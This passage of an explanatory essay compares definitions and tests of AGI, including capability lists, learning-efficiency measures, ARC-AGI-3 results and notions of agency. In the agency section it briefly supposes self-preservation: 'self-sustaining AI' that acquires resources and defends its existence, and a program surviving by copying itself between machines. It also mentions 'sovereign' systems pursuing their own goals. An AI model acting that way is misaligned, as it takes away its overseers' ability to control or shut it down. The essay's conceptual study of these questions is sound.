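Many of the zeros show only that a model missed a pass mark, and it may still have some of the ability. To earn any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz without searching the internet. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. A far more reliable model that hallucinated on 6% would also get zero. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's visual processing score drops from 40% to almost nothing, because the model earned no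 points for visual reasoning or for scanning a complex picture. It had earned half the points for perception and two-thirds of those for generating images. Because a single zero can lower the geometric mean this much, the abilities need to be measured more finely than a pass mark allows.

### Equal weights

CHC theory doesn't imply that each ability should count for a tenth of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth and because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it a larger weight, but the same may not be true of AI systems.

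As with a mean over tasks, the total depends on how a grader divides the abilities. If a grader merged general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one ability called "acquired knowledge" and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 47%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%.

No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as well on all ten abilities. The table is therefore good evidence of progress between 2023 and 2025 but weak evidence that GPT-5 was "57% of the way" to AGI. The last 43 points could take much more or much less work than the first 57.

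The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning a sequence of actions is worth one. A system that can't plan could score 99%, although it would struggle with almost any long project. Agnosticism about how much each of the ten broad abilities matters doesn't explain why one narrow skill should count four times as much as another.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

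Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by not calculating a total. Their list has eight basic faculties and two that combine the others:

- **Perception** is taking in and interpreting images, sound and text.
- **Generation** is producing text, speech or actions.
- **Attention** is focusing on what matters.
- **Learning** is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory** is keeping and retrieving information over time.
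- **Reasoning** is drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition** is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions** include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks.
- **Problem solving** combines faculties such as reasoning and planning to overcome an obstacle.
- **Social cognition** combines faculties to interpret social situations and respond to them.

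The test protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be "held out", or kept private so that developers can't train a system on them. An independent organization should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Third, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile.

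A system might score at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for social cognition, and its profile would show both. Burnell and colleagues count a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They expect a system that scores above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations, but they don't make this the official threshold for AGI.

Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, because each faculty halves the number who qualify. The true share would be larger because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. A system that scored above the median on all ten would be more evenly capable than a typical person.

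Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is partly fair. Some pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* come from measured human performance, but the human standard varies from test to test. Full marks on one set of pattern puzzles require a result in the top 10% of people. The pass mark for SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, is 80%, but people average 88.9% on a subset of it, according to Khoja and Hiscott, so a system could pass and still do worse than a typical person.

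The DeepMind framework would use the same sample of people throughout, which is a better experimental design than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scores for real systems are based on uneven standards. But Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only for hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests didn't exist in March 2026. When they released the framework, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest has since finished, and zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a winning entry on executive functions.

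### Learning, speed and social cognition

The two lists overlap a good deal, but some systems would fare very differently under them. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for learning and test it mostly through long-term memory storage, which they describe as the ability to keep learning new information. A grader teaches the system something, such as a procedure for cleaning up data, and checks whether it can still use what it learned after a week's worth of other experiences. This is done in a new session with external tools switched off, because tools can hide a missing ability.

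Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind separate learning, which is acquiring knowledge, from memory, which is keeping it. On their account, a system that masters a new card game in ten minutes but has forgotten it the next day learns well and remembers badly. Hendrycks and colleagues would give that system no credit in the storage category, just like a system that never understood the game. The DeepMind list is more useful for diagnosing what went wrong. It also distinguishes several kinds of learning, including learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice.

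Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10% of the total AGI score. They compare a system's pace on ten simple tasks with that of an average well-educated adult, and they include the time the system spends "thinking". Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed but don't treat it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their reason is convincing, since a developer could raise a model's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme by running it on faster chips. Leaving speed out altogether would still be a mistake, because a self-driving car that recognizes a pedestrian too late is useless however accurate it is.

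The treatment of social cognition differs even more. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several categories: common sense includes a basic understanding of others' feelings, captioning images requires recognizing facial expressions, and reasoning includes two points for inferring what someone else knows or believes. None of their tests requires a system to cooperate or negotiate with anyone. Burnell and colleagues include both skills, along with persuasion and deception, which they note could be harmful. Todd's examples of things AI still did worse than almost all humans included running a vending machine while someone tried to scam it. A system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests and still fall for scams. This supports Todd's suspicion that a full score wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

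### Human abilities as a standard for machines

CHC theory describes patterns in human test scores, and those patterns may not hold in machines. When a person repeats a list of digits correctly, a psychologist can infer something about their memory in general, because people who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others. A machine could repeat digits perfectly but be very bad at remembering faces.

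Raven's matrices, which psychologists use to measure reasoning, are a real example. The test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the puzzles than when they saw the pictures. The models could apparently do much of the reasoning but had trouble seeing the shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by scoring the written and visual versions separately. They also treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning rather than a proxy for overall intelligence.

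Their reply deals with the use of one test to predict everything else, but it doesn't fully justify the ten categories, which still come from how abilities cluster in people. Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence, including brain imaging and studies of patients, but this evidence is also about humans. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines, and machines will probably have abilities people lack. They also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's performance on real tasks.

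This objection has limited force against a definition of AGI. AGI is supposed to be as general as a human, so a list of human abilities is a reasonable standard even if machines are organized differently. Burnell and colleagues judge only what a system can accomplish and don't require it to have a humanlike memory or attention mechanism. The objection is stronger against predictions based on test scores. A high score on ten faculties is good evidence that a person will cope with an unfamiliar job, but whether the same is true of a machine still needs testing.

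A list of human abilities can also exclude some people. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, a blind adult would lose all ten points for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the picture version of the pattern puzzles. Their maximum score would be 84%, although blindness doesn't make anyone less generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues handle this case better because they note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The same allowance would mean that a text-only AI could lack sight and hearing and still be a candidate for AGI.

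## The ability to learn new tasks

Some definitions of AGI treat the ability to learn, rather than any list of abilities, as the core of general intelligence. A blind person, for example, usually finds other ways to do a job that most people do by sight. These definitions distinguish competence, which is what a system can do without further learning, from learning ability, which is how well and how efficiently it acquires new skills.

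### Children, experts and software

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that people use "intelligent" to describe both the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, whether or not the expert is still learning. The distinction is easy to miss because human experts got their skills by learning. Drexler separates the two abilities with a thought experiment in which a drug or a neurological defect stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. The scientist can still solve research problems, and Drexler expects that we would still consider the scientist intelligent.

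The example shows that competence doesn't require lasting learning, but it may still require short-term learning. To solve a research problem in an afternoon, the scientist has to take in the details, try an idea and try another when it fails. If the injury also erased every thought after a few seconds, the scientist would lose most of their brilliance.

In AI, Drexler argues, separating learning from competence is standard practice:

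| Aspect | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Happen together | Can happen separately |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Unavoidable | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Downloading |

A developer can train a system, freeze it and release the frozen version as stable software. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, is a clear example, because the finished system no longer needs the rewards to perform. The row on learning from experience describes current systems less accurately than the other rows do, because even a frozen language model now picks up new information from its instructions and the results of its actions while it works.

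Drexler also treats learning as a capability like any other, which a system could exercise by building new services instead of changing itself. A tester can therefore measure learning much like other capabilities, by giving the system an unfamiliar task, letting it practice and scoring the result. The formal definitions differ over which tasks to use, how to count practice, and whether to adjust the score for what the system already knew.

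### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects dozens of definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condenses them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The paper then expresses this definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a few rounds and change its guess. The formula for the agent's universal intelligence is:

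Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that follows computable rules and pays out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

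An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect result in the 20-bit environment therefore adds as much as earning 0.1% of the available reward in the 10-bit one. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen, has the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov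 complexity K of every environment.

The formula rewards fast learning, but how much depends on the time available. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per round after that. The quick agent has the higher total until round 640, when the explorer catches up. In their formula, the trade-off depends on each environment, which may give most of its total reward early or late.

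However, universal intelligence doesn't separate learning from knowledge. An agent with the right behaviour built in earns reward from the start. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers could score very highly, and they don't object to this, since such a machine would still solve a huge range of problems. Their measure is therefore closer to a measure of success in unfamiliar settings than of learning ability alone.

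The choice of weights is also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect little effect for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Bennett (2025) objects more strongly in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that any software agent is optimal under a suitable choice of machine.

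Practical versions have to sample environments and approximate their complexity. Legg and Veness worked on one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Another is José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it generates interactive environments and can accommodate agents of very different speeds and abilities. None of these measures sets a threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score, but they suspect the score might not be very high, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

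### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the problem that a developer can "buy" skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out the averaging over possible courses of practice, each task contributes:

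value of the skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the task's solution that the system had before it began to practice. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, so repeating what it has already learned adds nothing. Generalization difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the final solution has to go beyond both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen set of tasks.

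Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same level. The game has a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both systems start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.4 units of experience and the other needs 1.0. If we ignore the value term, the faster learner scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1, and the slower one scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. A third system has the full solution built in. It has nothing left to generalize, so it scores zero however well it plays.

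That zero is the main difference from universal intelligence, which would give the third system full credit for its winnings. It also conflicts with ordinary usage, in which Drexler's expert is intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and testing and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. His formula relies on algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity), so no one can calculate it exactly either.

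### Adaptation with limited resources

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang develops the idea in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which contrasts a system that has a fixed solution for each problem with a human mind, whose solution to the same problem often changes with experience. A pocket calculator therefore has no intelligence by this definition, even if its answers are always correct. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) similarly defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments using limited resources.

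Legg and Hutter objected to an earlier version of Wang's definition. They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, mentioning them adds nothing to the definition. If a vastly more powerful kind of computer became possible, they said, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They added that nobody would rate a rat with human-level learning above a human just because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a good argument against measuring intelligence relative to brain size, but it is weaker against Wang's definition. Wang requires a system to cope with too little time and information, but doesn't rate it higher for having a smaller brain.

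Another problem is that a system could adapt constantly and still do everything badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which would fit how people describe animals and human experts.

Wang's definition covers intelligence of any degree, so using it to define AGI requires adding a human standard. Bennett, who builds on Wang, adds one by defining an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would choose useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett also requires autonomy and motives, so the definition goes beyond learning.

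Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus at least one more. This definition doesn't require weighting tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, if an AI can learn organic chemistry faster than any human but can't learn to run an experiment by hand, neither the AI nor the human scientist is more adaptable. Using a scientist as the benchmark also sets a high bar, because most people have never done scientific research.

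### Which tasks a general learner must learn

The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no system can be good at learning literally "arbitrary" tasks. Suppose a system has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. Most people would say 0, because the digits alternate. If every continuation is equally likely, as the theorem assumes, 1 is just as likely as 0, and following the pattern is no better than tossing a coin. Learning works only when the world has some regularity and the learner tends to look for it.

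Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight, so that patterns tend to continue. Chollet avoids it by limiting the measure to a chosen scope of tasks, and argues that for AGI the scope should be what humans can learn. Humans are much less general than they might seem. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and cannot do it in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim and skydive, but would not survive on Venus.

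A workable definition based on learning therefore needs a set of tasks that the reference human can learn, a required level of skill for each task, and a limit on practice. The system's score is the share of tasks on which it reaches the required skill within that limit. This still measures task coverage, but after practice instead of before it. Chollet adds that a fair comparison requires similar starting knowledge, which is the hardest condition to meet with a model already trained on much of the internet.

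### Three times at which a model can learn

A language model can learn in training, within a context window, or continually after deployment.

In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model acquires most of its knowledge this way.

A context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. If a user pastes in the rules of a new card game, the model can play the game without any change to its weights, but only while the rules remain in the window.

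Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills after deployment. An employee does this when they learn from a mistake in March and avoid a similar one in June.

A model with frozen weights and a context window resembles Drexler's injured scientist. It can learn during an afternoon's work but retains none of what it learned the next day, unless the software around it saves a record. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects this limitation.

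In test-time training, a program adjusts a model's weights on each new problem before answering it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that this approach scored 53.5% in a 2024 competition on abstract puzzles. But learning one puzzle at a time is much easier than accumulating thousands of lessons without forgetting earlier ones.

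### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this with original puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

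The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, which humans seem to have from birth or soon after. This is meant to give people and machines the same starting point. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organizers use for evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions.

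The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a system gets 100% for a level if it matches the human number of actions and up to 115% if it uses fewer. The penalty for using more is quadratic, so a system that takes 40 actions where people take 20 gets about 25%. A system gets 0% for a level it doesn't finish. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the score.

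The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. About 500 members of the public took part, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%. The low scores were partly due to the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. Humans also lost their advantage in efficiency, although the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial logic exactly.

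Memory also affected the score. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes a long record. These two changes alone raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated one-sixth as much text.

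The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
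|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people and AI to still differ in efficiency even after AI could finish the games. In its notes, Astra described each game in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played.

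ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra did not. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players keep their thoughts between moves.

Other companies caught up within weeks. By November 20, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some smaller models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that come with worked examples, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can infer rules from examples evidently can't always discover them by exploring.

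ARC Prize warned before these results that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite way to win, unlike much of life. For example, an employee who joins a struggling company has to learn what is wrong without a clear signal of when they have succeeded.

ARC-AGI-3 also differs from Chollet's formula in that it counts the experience a system gains within a game, but not what it learned in training. In 2019 Chollet wrote that testers shouldn't use a test based on core knowledge for systems that start with much more than that, and Astra starts with far more. The foundation suspects that training had already inflated scores on its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping games private and making them unlike the public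 ones reduces this risk. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules from little practice, but it doesn't show how efficiently Astra acquired that ability.

### Learning after deployment in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 can learn tasks that didn't exist when their training ended. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel, so knowledge of the original probably helped. The ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence because their designers avoided similarities with existing games.

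How long the learning lasts depends on the harness. OpenAI says that in its products, a model keeps its reasoning during a conversation and summarizes the record when it gets too long. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless it is stored elsewhere. In ARC Prize's standard harness, notes last for one game.

A model can also store what it has learned as software. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. A later session could reuse these programs without any loss of performance if someone kept the files. This is a form of lasting learning, but it suits skills that a program can capture. Knowing how to tell when a particular client is unhappy seems harder to store in a useful file.

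None of these methods changes the model's weights. Companies still release new models separately, some with a date in the name, such as GPT-5.6 Luna 2026-07-30. A developer can train the next release on users' experience, and then every copy benefits at once, as in Drexler's table. But the model in use does not become more skilled from one day to the next the way a person does.

The late-2026 models have learned as efficiently as people within a task, and they can carry some of what they learn forward in notes and code. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model would improve as much as a new employee over six months in a job, because most of its games take people only a few minutes. Evidence over that longer period is needed to show that a model meets a definition that requires continual learning.

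### The cost in data and computing power

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks current systems learn too wastefully to count as generally intelligent. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Bach argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer even the simplest query. It would be more compact than a human and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better.

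The comparison of data is hard to dispute, since no one reads even a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Chollet's account of core knowledge weakens the common reply that evolution has already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution passes information into genes very slowly, and only about stable features of the world, so a newborn can't have inherited anything like the contents of a library.

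A better reply is that a model only has to be trained once. Drexler points out that AI systems can pool experience and pass on knowledge by downloading it, whereas every human has to learn from scratch. If millions of people use one trained model, the amount of training data per user may be modest. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, quoted in the same article, adds that predicting text is a special kind of training because it requires considerable knowledge of the world, and a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. Both replies are reasons to think the method is useful, but neither shows that the model learns more efficiently.

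Inefficient learning matters most where data is scarce, and Bennett notes that far more problems have little data than have a lot. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argued in April that AI reasoning works reliably only in fields where the model has enough background knowledge and gets exact feedback on its answers. Astra's later success with unfamiliar games suggests that models now need less background knowledge, but those games all give exact feedback when the player finishes a level.

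The figures on computing cost also favor Bach, though less clearly. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 semi-private games. That is about 27 times the roughly $12.78 per game, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid its human testers. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, but the testers' pay is the closer comparison because Astra's bill is a market price that covers much more than electricity. Computing prices can fall quickly, and a system that is too expensive to use this year might be cheap in a few years without getting any better at learning.

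Whether Bach's objection disqualifies these systems depends on the definition. It doesn't matter under universal intelligence, which ignores how much computing a system uses and doesn't penalize prior knowledge. It matters a lot under Chollet's formula, where training data increases the priors, and under Bennett's definition, which includes data and energy efficiency. But Bach's standard is too high for AGI as most people define it, because AGI only has to learn as well as a human does. A system that had read far less than a human and learned much better would be a superhuman learner.

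## Autonomy and goal-directed agency

A system might be able to learn any task a human can and still do nothing until someone gives it an instruction. Whether it would count as AGI depends on whether the definition requires agency, a word people use for at least four different properties.

### Four properties called agency

Autonomy is working for long stretches without human direction. Goal-directedness is choosing actions for their expected effect on some outcome in the world. Expected-utility maximization is a more precise idea, in which the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An agent might also pursue an unbounded long-term goal, such as making as much money as possible, which it can never finish and can always use more resources to pursue.

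A system can have some of these properties without the rest:

| System | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Expected-utility maximization | Unbounded long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | No | Only trivially | No |
| Translation program | High, if it runs unattended | No | Only trivially | No |
| Chess program | For one game | Within the game | Yes, over game results | No |
| Long-running coding agent | Hours or longer | Yes, for the assigned task | No explicit utilities | No, the task ends |

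Autonomy and goal-directedness are separate properties. A translation program can work through a queue of documents without supervision. If its developers trained it to imitate human translators, it chooses a word because a translator would probably use it, without considering the effect on readers. A coding agent that has to ask permission before every command has little autonomy, but it still chooses commands by predicting which ones will help fix the bug.

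Suppose a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. One move gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a draw, so the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Another move gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, for an expected utility of 0.60. The program plays the first move, which is safer and has the higher expected utility. It is a full expected-utility maximizer, even though its goal doesn't extend beyond the current game.

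*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) argues that a chess program is not trying to win. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't react when an opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes or look for more games to win. These points show that the program's goal is very narrow, not that it has no goal. Assuming that it is trying to win makes it possible to predict its moves well in positions nobody has seen before, but doesn't help predict what it does off the board.

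### Definitions with and without autonomy

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" but doesn't specify how autonomous they must be. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes autonomy one of three properties that match the initials of AGI: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that a machine that did the same could replace them outright.

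Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better, without help or oversight. No human meets that standard. He calls a system with expert skill at most tasks but limited autonomy "partial" AGI. He doesn't require full AGI to have goals of its own. He distinguishes obedient systems, which take their goals from a user, from "sovereign" ones, which mainly follow their own, though he expects autonomy and sovereignty to usually go together. In his policy proposal, he also assumes that a system can have some of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence without the others, because he wants developers to build powerful "Tool AI" that never combines all three at a high level.

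Morris and colleagues' separate scale for autonomy has six levels:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing documents |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program |
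| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | The AI works alone | A fully autonomous personal assistant |

Better systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one, for example because it is safer. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", a system that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. A system could get full marks on their ten abilities without being able to pay for its own computers. It is also possible that a much less versatile program could survive for years by copying itself from one machine to another.

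Product descriptions use the word "agent" just as inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording is about independence from the user, while Anthropic's is about who decides on the steps. Neither requires the system to choose its own task. The survey scores autonomy and goal-directed behavior separately, so a system can rank high on one and low on the other.

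Much of the disagreement over autonomy disappears once a definition distinguishes the ability to work without direction from permission to do so. A coding agent, for example, has the same abilities whether or not its user has to approve every command. Morris and colleagues' scale mostly records what people allow. Aguirre's definition and the charter's seem to concern ability, which a tester can measure by withholding help and seeing how long the system keeps making progress. Any definition meant to show when AI could replace workers should include that ability, because an employer who has to supervise every step saves little labor.

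### The 2019 exchange on utility maximization

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo assessed Drexler's proposal that general ability could come from a collection of bounded AI services. Ngo complained that the term "service" was fuzzy. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that "AGI" was relatively crisp because it meant something that approximates an expected-utility maximizer.

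Ngo answered that AGIs might resemble utility maximizers, but that this trait shouldn't be part of their definition. Ngo considered it an open empirical question whether the first system able to do everything people expect of an AGI would have this trait. Dai's definition would settle that question by wording alone, since it would exclude a machine that did all human cognitive work but didn't maximize anything.

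Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Dai's description fit the "AGI agent" that Drexler was arguing against. But Shah added that, taken literally, the description excluded nothing, since all behavior maximizes some expected utility.

Shah had given the proof a month earlier, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any system and list what it would do in every possible situation. Then define its utility function as follows:

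U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The history h is everything that has happened so far. The system scores 1 at every step by doing what it would have done anyway, and any other behavior scores less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes its utility, and so does a calculator, though nobody would say that either has goals.

This proof challenges a popular argument that any very intelligent AI must have goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap their drink three times, collect three pennies and leave them with the drink they started with. "Coherence arguments" of this kind show that an agent whose preferences aren't circular and meet a few similar conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Some readers concluded that a superintelligent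 system must pursue goals in a dangerous way, because it would surely avoid being exploited. Shah replied that these arguments describe how to act on preferences an agent already has, but don't establish that it has any or that its preferences concern the future of the world.

### Attempts to repair the definition

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence depends on an agent's inner preferences and beliefs, so an observer can't judge it from behavior alone. The utility function that Shah constructs for the twitching robot corresponds to nothing inside the robot. A system with conflicting preferences loses things it cares about,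 which gives it a reason to become more consistent. Grace's reply makes it meaningful to call a system a maximizer, but only if the system already has preferences.

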